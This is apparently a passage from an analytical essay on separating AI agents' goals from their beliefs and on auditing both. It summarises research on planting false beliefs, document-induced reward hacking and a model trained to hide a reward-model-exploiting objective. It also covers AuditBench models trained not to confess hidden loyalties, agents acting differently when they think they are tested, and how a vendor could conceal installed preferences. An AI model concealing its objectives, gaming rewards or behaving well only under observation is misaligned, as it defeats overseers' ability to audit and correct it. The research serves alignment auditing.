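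A more technical objection is that the bets measure what tends to accompany a policy, not what the policy causes. Suppose an emergency loan scheme raises welfare from 40 to 50 in a crisis and makes no difference in normal times, when welfare is 80. If traders expect the government to adopt the scheme only in a crisis, they will predict welfare of 50 with it and 80 without it, and a useful scheme will look harmful. Hanson replies that this bias arises when the decision reflects information that traders don't have. He would let officials with inside information trade, and would have the government make a small share of decisions at random, so that bets on those decisions measure what policies cause. This seems sound for small, frequent decisions, but a government could hardly decide at random whether to go to war.

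Critics also doubt that anyone could define welfare well enough, since speculators will reward whatever raises the official number. Hanson answers that the measure can include anything voters care about, that representatives can revise it, and that existing governments also have to weigh these things. But this freedom lets representatives put beliefs into the measure. If voters are convinced that tariffs make a country rich, their representatives could count high tariffs as part of welfare. Speculators would then correctly predict that tariffs raise the measure, without betting on whether tariffs make the country rich.

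## What unbiased beliefs are, and how goals distort them

Futarchy pays speculators for being right, whatever policy they prefer. A purchased agent has no such safeguard, so the customer has to check its beliefs as well as its goal. The customer can reasonably demand that the beliefs be unbiased, meaning that their errors don't tend to push the agent towards conduct that would serve some goal or party. Demanding that every belief be true would be too strict, because an honest agent with little evidence will often be wrong.

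Unbiased beliefs are easy to confuse with three other kinds of good belief:

- *Accurate* beliefs are close to the truth.
- *Calibrated* beliefs match frequencies. If the agent gives many events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen.
- *Honestly reported* beliefs are the ones the agent acts on.

Unbiased beliefs may be inaccurate. An agent that has seen only ten deliveries from each supplier will misjudge most suppliers, but it will overrate some and underrate others, so no supplier can count on gaining from the agent's errors.

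Calibrated beliefs can still be biased. Suppose an agent expects every supplier to fail on 10% of deliveries. Half of the suppliers are A's partners, which fail on 15%, and half are A's rivals, which fail on 5%. Overall, 10% of deliveries fail, as the agent forecast, but the agent overrates every partner and underrates every rival.

An honest report can still be biased. The misinformed agent believes that B fails 30% of the time and will say so to anyone who asks, so an auditor who looks only for lies would not detect its bias. The agent with the hidden preference for A knows that the rate is 5% but might claim 30% to justify its orders. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) makes the same distinction for language models. A model might fail to say what it thinks, or its goals might distort what it thinks, and either can happen without the other.

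### A good score with ten bad forecasts

An agent can also be biased despite high average accuracy. Suppose an agent forecasts 1,000 deliveries, each with a 5% chance of failing, and gives the right figure for 990 of them. The other ten are orders it could place with either A or B, and for these it puts B's chance of failing at 30%. Suppose an auditor can find out how all 1,000 deliveries would have gone. One common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0.

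| | Right on all 1,000 | Slanted on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 5% | 5.25% |
| Failures the agent expects | 50 | 52.5 |
| Average squared error | 0.0475 | 0.0481 |
| Orders placed with B, out of ten | 10 | 0 |
| Expected cost of the ten orders | 850 | 1,000 |

Chance alone typically moves the number of failures by about seven in either direction, enough to hide a difference of 2.5. Looking only at the ten slanted forecasts wouldn't settle the matter either. B would probably fail at most once in ten deliveries, but a supplier with a true failure rate of 30% would do as well about 15% of the time.

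The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. At current prices, raising the agent's estimate of B's failure rate from 5% to 19% would not change its orders, while raising it from 19% to 21% would send every order to A. An auditor therefore needs to know which beliefs the agent's choices depend on, and how close each one is to the point where the choice changes.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* gives a real example, in which language models trained to believe they were worthless became less likely to state a need. General tests would mostly have missed this belief. In two of the three models, accuracy on factual questions differed by at most 2.5 points between versions trained on negative and positive beliefs. In the third, negative beliefs lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 5.5 points. The models also refused 94% to 100% of harmful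 requests whatever they had been trained to believe, so a standard safety test would have shown little.

### Unbiased by what standard?

Calling a belief slanted implies that there is a neutral belief to compare it with. Suppose a new supplier, D, charges 80, as B does, and two agents have different priors about it. The first starts as if it had seen one failure in 20 deliveries, and the second as if it had seen six in 20. D then makes ten deliveries to other customers, and one fails. By Bayes' rule, the first agent now estimates D's failure rate at 2/30, or 7%, and the second at 7/30, or 23%. The first buys from D and the second from A, though both have handled the evidence correctly. If D's record grew to 100 deliveries with ten failures, their estimates would be 9% and 13%, and both would buy from D.

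Economic theories differ on whether such agents can both be right. Most microeconomic models assume that everyone starts from the same prior, as Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) explain in *Optimal Expectations*. Under this assumption, called the Harsanyi doctrine, people can't "agree to disagree", in Aumann's phrase. Savage's theory allows any prior, but Brunnermeier and Parker object that a theory that allows arbitrary beliefs has little predictive power.

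One reason to think some priors are objectively better than others is that a prior is often an estimate based on similar cases. If 500 earlier new suppliers had an average failure rate of 8%, an agent that starts with an estimate of 30% for the next one needs a reason for the higher figure. Some priors also do badly by almost anyone's standard, such as dogmatic priors that stop an agent from ever testing them.

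But records alone don't determine the prior. Somebody has to decide whether D resembles all new suppliers or only the cheap ones, and a vendor could pick whichever comparison favors A. With no records, choosing between 5% and 30% partly means choosing whether to risk passing over a cheap supplier or suffering failed deliveries. A hospital might want the 30% prior to avoid failed deliveries. It would be tidier for the hospital to put its caution into its goal, by counting failures as worse. But changing the stakes can affect its orders in the same way as changing the probability, so the orders may not reveal which it has done.

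If one prior is objectively right, an auditor can compare the agent's prior with the records and treat any gap as a fault. If choosing a prior is partly a matter of values, the parties have to agree on one, as they do on a goal, and the auditor checks that the agent started from that prior. The first approach seems right for suppliers with long records, and the second for situations nobody has faced before.

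Another check doesn't require settling the dispute. If the agent would have given a different failure rate for B had the vendor earned its commission from B instead of A, the belief is slanted, whatever the right figure is. A similar comparison can test the influence of the agent's own goal, by giving two agents the same evidence and opposite goals and seeing whether they reach the same beliefs.

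### The pleasure of hope

People would often fail this comparison, and Brunnermeier and Parker offer a theory of why. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief makes them happier before they know the outcome. In the simplest version, a person acts in one period and gets the result in the next. Leaving out a discount factor, the person's average well-being is

W = ½ · Ê[u] + ½ · E[u]

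Here u is the utility of the result, Ê averages it using the person's own beliefs, and E averages it using the true probabilities. The person acts to maximise Ê[u]. An unconscious process sets the beliefs, and the theory assumes it does so to maximise W.

Suppose a baker earns 1 for each customer and enjoys looking forward to her earnings. She bakes for the number of customers she expects, and misjudging the average costs her 0.05 times the square of her error. The true average is 100. If she expects 101, she looks forward to earning 1 more and loses only 0.05. If she expects 110, she looks forward to 10 more and loses 5, which is the best balance available. At 120, the gain and the loss are both 20. A little optimism costs her little compared with the pleasure it brings, because the pleasure grows in proportion to the error and the cost grows with its square. If mistakes cost ten times as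 much, her best overestimate would be 1 instead of 10.

The balance can fail when nothing limits the optimism. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* considers an agent that values optimism and dislikes the effort it must make to reach a target. If the agent can believe anything, it believes that luck will take it exactly to the target, so it makes no effort.

Brunnermeier and Parker also show how identical people can come to disagree. In their example, a risky asset has a 75% chance of rising a little and otherwise falls sharply. In equilibrium, 78% of investors overestimate the chance of a rise at 82% and buy the asset, while 22% underestimate it at 38% and bet against it. The two beliefs give equal well-being, so even knowing an investor's goal completely would not reveal which belief the investor holds.

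These investors may also update perfectly. Brunnermeier and Parker note that the distorted beliefs can be treated as priors, which the person then revises by Bayes' rule. An auditor who tested only how an agent responds to new evidence would miss the distortion. The distortion depends on the goal. If people got no pleasure from anticipation, true beliefs would be best for them, so a purchasing agent that cares only about the price paid has no such reason to deceive itself.

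### Beliefs that serve a purpose

Bénabou and Tirole (2016) add practical motives in *Mindful Economics*. Confidence helps people persevere with long projects, and someone who sincerely believes in their own talent is better at convincing others of it. People protect such beliefs by avoiding information, by failing to take in bad news, and by doing things they can later treat as evidence about themselves. For example, someone with worrying symptoms might take on a strenuous task to prove they are well.

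Some of the evidence comes from a study, described by Bénabou and Tirole, in which college students learned the true average earnings in different fields. Students who had guessed $1,000 too low raised the forecast of their own earnings by $347, while those who had guessed $1,000 too high cut theirs by only $159, though the second figure was less statistically secure. Intelligence doesn't reliably prevent such distortions. In other studies, people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy reasoned better about neutral questions but were more prone to self-serving errors on charged ones, such as gun control.

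The experiment closest to the swap test used a real lawsuit over a traffic accident. Both members of each pair read the same case file, then bargained over a settlement, one for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. The experimenters rewarded them for correctly predicting what outsiders would consider fair and how the judge had ruled. When people knew their role before reading, their predictions differed widely and bargaining often failed. The gap was much smaller when they learned their role only after reading, so the goal had its effect mainly while they were taking in the evidence.

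This suggests that replacing a person's goal can leave their beliefs biased toward the old one. An advocate who changed sides after reading the file would presumably still remember it in a way that favors the first side. But a goal acquired after a belief has formed can also distort it. In another experiment, people predicted a series of events, then received random stakes in the outcomes and predicted again. If their first prediction implied a low payoff, they showed a significant tendency to reverse it.

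Conjecture's short essay *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023) takes this further. It treats biases as a sign that people's values, beliefs and ways of deciding were never separate, rather than as errors in a system that keeps them apart. On this view, a person can separate them with effort, one question at a time. The essay presents no data. The lawsuit experiment supports a milder view, since people who read the file before being given a role mostly kept the beliefs they had formed.

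### Agents that rewrite their own observations

An agent could also interfere with the evidence before it arrives. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent replace what its sensors report. They consider four agents modelled on AIXI:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
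| Reward seeker | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next observation | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use, because invented data rule out little |

Let *P* be the reward seeker's probability that the box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it can earn honestly if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward when there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not before. If honest work earns 0.6, that threshold is about 71%.

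These agents need not believe anything false. The reward seeker knows that it set the signal itself and, as Ring and Orseau note, it still receives the rest of its information. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker replace their real observations, so they stop learning about the world. Similarly, a purchasing agent whose goal was a low figure in the cost column might edit the column while knowing what the firm had paid.

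Ring and Orseau argue for these results and give full proofs only where they can. No computer could run the agents they describe. Their claim about the knowledge seeker covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. The other three agents go wrong because their goals concern their own inputs or predictions. A goal about the world itself would give an agent less reason to use the box, but it would again be hard to specify what in the world the goal refers to.

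### What an honest learner never finds out

A goal can shape beliefs even when the agent reads every piece of evidence fairly, because the goal determines what the agent investigates. Ring and Orseau describe an agent that wants only to preserve its own program. If it comes to believe that an action briefly deletes the program, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the danger later disappeared.

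The purchasing agent can have the same problem. Suppose a firm first tells it to avoid failed deliveries at any price. Supplier A charges 120 this year and never fails. Supplier D charges 80 and actually fails 5% of the time. Based on the records of other new suppliers, the agent believes there is a 20% chance that D fails 5% of the time and an 80% chance that it fails 30% of the time, for an average failure rate of 25%. So it buys from A all year and learns nothing about D.

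A second agent, identical except that it minimised cost, would have expected D to cost 80 + 25 = 105 and bought from it. After 20 deliveries with one failure, it would put D's failure rate at about 7%. Suppose A then cuts its price to 100, and the firm changes the first agent's goal to minimising cost. The first agent still expects D to cost 105, so it stays with A. The second expects D to cost about 87 and keeps buying from it. The agents now have the same goal, they started with the same prior, and neither has reasoned badly, but the first costs the firm an extra 15 per order.

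A far-sighted agent would correct this by trying D, which costs an expected 5 more on the next order but has a one-in-five chance of saving 15 on every order after that. So the inherited belief matters most when the agent looks only one order ahead, when trials are expensive, or when the chance to investigate has passed.

The first agent would pass the swap test as stated, because its beliefs about suppliers didn't change when its goal did. But those beliefs still reflect what the old goal gave it reason to learn. A better test would compare the agent with one that had the new goal from the start. If the two act differently, the owner could let the first agent investigate again before relying on it. Keeping the raw records would also help, because the agent could reread evidence it had interpreted with the old goal in mind. The records would still have no information about deliveries it never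 ordered.

### Motivated reasoning in language models

Howe and Carroll tested whether training a language model towards one kind of answer distorts its reasoning when it later receives contrary instructions. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. Over ten rounds, Howe and Carroll generated 16 responses to each prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

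They then gave the model a "constitution", a list of principles that favoured the opposite behaviour, and had a larger model rate its reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). In all five settings, the model followed the constitution less as training went on, and its reasoning became more motivated. One model, trained to prefer immediate payoffs and then told to value long-term benefit, played down a delayed reward because, it wrote, it might not need the reward in a year. Such reasoning sometimes led a small monitoring model to approve answers it had rejected when shown the answers alone.

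One of the two researchers rated 50 of the responses to check the larger model's ratings. The two sets of ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point of each other in 46. The study covers one small model, and Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they report no error bars. Their main prompt also asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before going through the principles, which may encourage rationalisation. With a stricter prompt, the model usually still showed more motivated reasoning over time, though it obeyed more often and the trend was less smooth. The ratings also describe what the model wrote, which may differ from what it believed.

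A goal in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight reasoning models from 2025 in 3,600 trials. The models reviewed company documents with ambiguous warning signs, such as a rise in workplace accidents that the safety coordinator played down. Some prompts added that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks.

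| | No stated objective | Profit objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended telling the board | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| Used financial reasoning to dismiss the risk | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| Used financial reasoning to support escalation | 56.0% | 46.1% |

The models also rated the same problems as less severe. They acknowledged the risk in over 99% of trials either way, so they hadn't overlooked it. An objective to maximise safety made almost no difference, perhaps because the models were already cautious without one.

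The severity ratings are the most direct evidence that the goal changed a belief, but they are ambiguous because, as So acknowledges, a model told to maximise profit might read "severity" as harm to the business. He therefore relies mainly on the recommendations to the board. But a recommendation is a decision, and a new goal can change a decision without changing any belief. The effect was also close to zero in three of the eight models and absent when the danger was obvious. In a small follow-up, when the most susceptible model reasoned for longer, the effect fell from about 20 points to 3.

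Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied three small open models as they answered multiple-choice questions with a hint attached. The models often switched to the hinted answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. A classifier trained on their internal activity could predict the switch before they had written any reasoning, about as well as another model that read all of the reasoning. This suggests that the models sometimes reach a conclusion before they produce the reasons for it. But a hint isn't a goal, and changing one's answer may be sensible when the hint is an expert's opinion.

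Other evidence suggests that the most capable models keep their beliefs fairly stable when the payoffs change. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested models on 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had 16 prompts, some requesting a probability and others a decision under various stakes. If a model has one belief about a case, an observer should be able to infer it from some answers and predict the rest. For the best models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The model's stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers together. Weaker models were much less consistent.

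These results don't contradict the studies of motivated reasoning. Smolin and Wilder stated the stakes explicitly, asked only yes-or-no questions about the world, and had not trained the models to favour an answer, whereas the profit objective was broad and the documents left room for interpretation. A more direct test would combine the two designs by asking models for the probability of a serious accident in the next quarter, with and without the profit objective. If that probability changed, it would be much harder to attribute the change to the model's goals rather than its beliefs.

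## Whether trained neural networks keep goals and beliefs apart

Asking a model for a probability with and without a profit objective assumes that it has a belief that could stay the same when its goal changes. But nobody designs that separation into a trained network. Its developer only adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well. Researchers have looked for a separation by trying to change what a network pursues and by trying to change what it believes.

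### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for a goal inside a network with 3.5 million weights. Other researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

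In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, three measures of the cheese's distance from the corner and from the fork predicted the network's choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese made a difference even after allowing for the number of steps. The network was apparently more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby, which fits Carlsmith's picture of a messy agent better than his picture of a clean one.

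For each image of a maze, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, called channels. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the channels track the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when it had the cheese in the same place. So the channels affect the network mostly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

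Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the usual route to the top-right corner. To measure its effect, the researchers removed the cheese, chose a target square, and averaged the probabilities of the moves that lead straight there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

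This is partial evidence for two of the four properties of a modular goal, location and replaceability. It is debatable, though, whether the edit replaced a goal. Mini and colleagues call the channels representations of the network's goal, but a channel that tracks cheese could equally be a belief about where the cheese is. In that case, the edited network would still have the goal of reaching the cheese, and the edit would have given it a false belief about the cheese's location.

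Some of the results favour the second reading. The edited network responded to the false location much as it responds to real cheese, heading for it in some mazes but not in others. There would be no reason to expect the same inconsistency if the edit had given the network a new goal of reaching that square. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, often because it had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Adding it made no difference, though one might expect it to strengthen a desire for cheese.

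Another vector drew the network towards the top-right corner, which looks more like a change of goal. But the researchers obtained it by comparing a maze with a version whose top-right point was higher up, so the vector may have made the network act as if the maze extended further.

The question is hard to settle because the network uses the cheese's position only to decide where to move. If it also had to report the position, a false belief would affect both its report and its route, while a new goal would affect only the route. The difference would matter to anyone hoping to control a more capable agent this way, because a false location can send an agent to the wrong square but can't give it a goal such as keeping every supplier solvent.

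The experiment provides less evidence about the other two properties. An observer can tell where the network represents the cheese as being, but not how strongly the cheese attracts it compared with the corner. A cheese vector from one maze can also work in another, but this shows portability only within one network, not between agents.

### Planting a false belief

Language models both answer questions and carry out tasks, so researchers can check whether an altered belief affects both. *Believe It or Not* does this with synthetic document fine-tuning, a method adapted from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. For each false claim, one model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the claim for granted, and the researchers train a second model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The main experiments plant 24 claims, one at a time, in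 Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentions the claim, but a model that believed it would answer differently. The trained models' answers usually reflected the false claims they were trained on, except for the most absurd ones.

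This is the kind of change the argument about goals and beliefs requires. The user's instruction was the same before and after training, but the model carried it out differently because of a false belief. However, the tests were about facts and not the model's aims, so they don't rule out that training also changed what the model was trying to do.

The researchers then tested how firmly the models held these beliefs. They told the models that their recent training had included something false, asked them to find the errors in a text containing the false claim, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Beliefs planted by training on documents mostly survived, but those planted by an instruction in the prompt often did not, even though they had affected the oven code just as effectively. A customer therefore could not tell from an agent's work alone how firmly it held the belief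 behind that work.

Longer reasoning didn't weaken planted beliefs much either. In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, they held up about equally well however long the model reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments). In one case its reasoning described 350°F as common advice, but its answer was still the planted 450°F.

Models held the least plausible beliefs less consistently. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that someone could look up, which seems a fair description of the gravity model. The cake model is closer to having an ordinary false belief.

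#### Looking for the belief inside the model

*Believe It or Not* also tested whether the false beliefs differ from true ones in the model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, in this case whether a statement is true. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

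In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes correctly classified most of the false claims, but misclassified all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five false but conceivable claims about earlier events.

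The probes might not help a customer, because "B fails 30% of the time" is a plausible claim about an obscure matter, much like the claims they missed. They were better at catching claims such as the one about gravity, which a vendor would have little reason to plant. Even a successful probe may have detected something other than disbelief, such as how often the training documents expressed surprise.

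Changing one belief can also disturb others. According to *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, planting false facts in a model with 3 billion weights moved related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. In a model with 8 billion weights, unrelated beliefs changed less, but related ones didn't always adjust. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the training affected answers less as questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

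Methods that try to change a belief by editing a few weights did worse. *Believe It or Not* broke each false story into single-sentence facts, then applied AlphaEdit, one of the best of these methods. The edited models often adopted one consequence of a claim but not the others. So even when a belief behaves as a unit, an editor may not be able to find one place where the network stores it. Egan made the same point about representations that are spread over a network.

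### Descriptions that change what a model pursues

Planting a belief about ovens does not change a model's goals, as far as anyone can tell, but planting a belief about the model itself may. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss whether the AI model Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, but training on them could make it more or less common. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary.

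Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately used the same kind of effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on texts discussing a model spec, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, and then trained them to behave well. Two models with identical behavioural training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier texts discussed.

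These results count against a clean split between goals and beliefs. If a purchasing agent is trained on text saying that agents of its type prefer supplier A, it may come to prefer A, even though the text contains only a claim about agents. A vendor could then install a preference without giving the agent any instructions or examples, and an auditor who searched the training data for orders to favour A would not find any.

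One could reply that the model had a stable goal all along, such as playing the character its developer intended, and only learned more about that character from the documents. Its goals and beliefs would then still be separate, but the separation would be of little use to a customer, because every specific aim the customer cares about would depend on the model's beliefs about itself. A customer who checked the goal would find only "act like the assistant described in training".

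### A hidden objective made of an aim and some beliefs

In 2025 Anthropic deliberately combined an aim with taught beliefs in a model trained to have a hidden objective, and had four teams of people investigate it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it.

The objective concerns reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. In the first stage, the researchers gave the model only beliefs, by training it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that include, for example, chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations or encouragement to vote.

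In the second stage, the researchers trained the model to prefer answers that exploited these biases over answers that didn't, but left out five of the biases. In the third stage, they trained it to hide what it was doing. This fits the same objective, because one of the biases in the documents was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that training has affected a model's behaviour.

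The second stage also made the model exploit the five omitted biases more often, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Learning 46 separate habits would not explain this. The natural explanation is that the model had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and worked out what to do from its beliefs about what they reward. If so, someone could change its behavior by teaching it about a new bias, without changing the aim.

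The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers, instead of training it on comparisons between better and worse ones, it did not generalise to the omitted biases. Testing only familiar cases might therefore not reveal whether a model has learned an aim or a set of habits.

The model may instead have been imitating the language models described in the documents, a possibility that the results of Hu and colleagues make harder to dismiss. If the documents led it to expect that language models exploit these biases, the second stage might have taught it to behave like them, and it would then exploit the omitted biases without caring about any score. To tell the two explanations apart, one could add another bias to the documents and state that language models never exploit it. The model would exploit that bias anyway if it wanted a high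 score, but not if it was imitating the description.

#### What an investigator could find

Before the third stage, the model often explained its behavior when an automated interviewer pressed it. For example, it attributed its film recommendations to the preferences of reward models. After the third stage, it almost never gave such explanations, even when the interviewer already had information about the biases or could write the start of the model's reply.

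Sheshadri and colleagues also tried two indirect methods. The first has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the second has it continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person. In the original model, the first had exposed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods worked before the third stage and essentially failed after it.

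Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. One of the 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a film recommendation or a needless decimal. It also responded to the training documents about the biases. This suggests the model had connected its different odd behaviors to what it had read.

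The feature would be a useful clue for an auditor, but it responds both to descriptions of a bias and to acting on it, so it could belong to the belief, the aim or a link between them. It also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its meaning isn't obvious. Sheshadri and colleagues held no auditing game of their own and don't know whether finding the feature would have led a team to the objective.

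### Audits by other models

AI agents can repeat this kind of investigation many times, but human teams can't once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave an agent the original hidden-objective model, along with tools for chatting with it, searching its training data and examining its internals. The agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had used this model while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate the agent's ability.

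Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and searching the training data. Searching the data makes sense for an objective of this kind because half of the objective came from documents that someone could find, but it requires access that a vendor may not give. An investigator can also stop too early. In one example, an agent used an interpretability tool to guess that its target recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it. This showed how the model behaves, but it would take further work to establish whether the model likes bottled water or thinks someone else does.

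*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. They trained the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and then told the models that they were PRISM-4. Reading about the behaviour was enough to make these models adopt it. The researchers then trained all 56 models not to confess.

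An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any of its guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
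| Writing the start of the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and passed back all the answers. Without it, the last three methods did no better than ordinary chat.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between the two kinds of model. Having the model continue plain text exposed the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. The gains were modest for models trained on demonstrations, and largely disappeared when the training against confession had explicitly penalised confessing. Tools for examining the model's internals also helped mainly with the document-trained models, and only after the weaker training against confession.

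The experiment tests whether an outsider can tell what a model is disposed to do. The two kinds of model probably differ because a document-trained model has absorbed a written description of its own behaviour, which an investigator can prompt it to continue. A model trained on demonstrations may have much less of a description to draw on. Both kinds sometimes confessed before the researchers trained them not to, so demonstrations must also give a model some knowledge of what it does.

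This means that an agent's buyer can most easily find the secret preferences that a vendor installs by describing them. A vendor who knew this would use demonstrations instead. Even the 58% figure comes from a test that was easier than a full check, because the investigator only had to name the behaviour. The answer "It favours supplier A" would have counted as a success without establishing whether the model liked A or distrusted B.

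Better evidence doesn't always lead to a better verdict. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some AuditBench tools produced informative clues when tested alone but did not help the investigator, which used the tools too little, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis.

### Believing that one is being tested

All these audits take place in tests, and what an agent does in a test depends partly on whether it believes it is being tested. Suppose the agent with the hidden preference for A values buying from A at 10 more than buying from B. It also expects the customer to replace it if an audit exposes the preference, and counts that as a loss of 1,000. It therefore buys from A only if it thinks the chance that an audit will expose it is below 1%. When it recognises a trial, it always buys from B, like a well-informed agent that wants only low cost. In ordinary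 use, where it thinks the chance is one in a thousand, it buys from A, with the same goal it had in the trial.

A well-meaning agent can look careless if it makes the opposite mistake and takes real orders for a rehearsal. It might try the riskiest supplier on the list because it thinks nobody will suffer if the goods don't arrive. The loss alone doesn't show whether the agent had a bad goal or misunderstood its situation. To tell, one has to ask what it would have done if it had known the orders were real, and how easily it could have found out. If it didn't bother with a quick check that would have told it, its false belief is itself some evidence about how much it cared.

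A developer could try to remove the effect of such beliefs by planting a false one, so that the model mistakes a test for ordinary use. Plausible planted beliefs survive a good deal of questioning, which gives this approach some support. But *Believe It or Not* raises the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model that knows about the technique could recognise planted facts by traces of training. A model that has reason to think its training contains lies about when people are watching it also has less reason to believe a true statement about that later.

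If an auditor can plant in a model the belief that it is unobserved, this would help the auditor find out what the model's goal leads it to do in that situation. To test the goal this way, the auditor would still need to confirm that the model held the belief during the test.

### Whether the goals are there to find

So far we have assumed that a network has a goal, even if it's hard to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is no objective way to measure how goal-directed a system is. In their view, such a measurement shows only how well some model of an agent fits the system.

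They first criticise attempts to infer goals from behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, treat a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the goal predicts what the system does. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese counts as wanting cheese. But if every path leads into a black hole, a mouse that wanders at random reaches it as reliably as one that wants to. Whether the definition counts the wandering mouse as wanting to reach the black hole depends on how someone chooses to describe the mouse's options.

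A goal can also be described at different levels of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The same path fits all three, and one can invent endless further distinctions. A second mouse makes the problem harder. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what each thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

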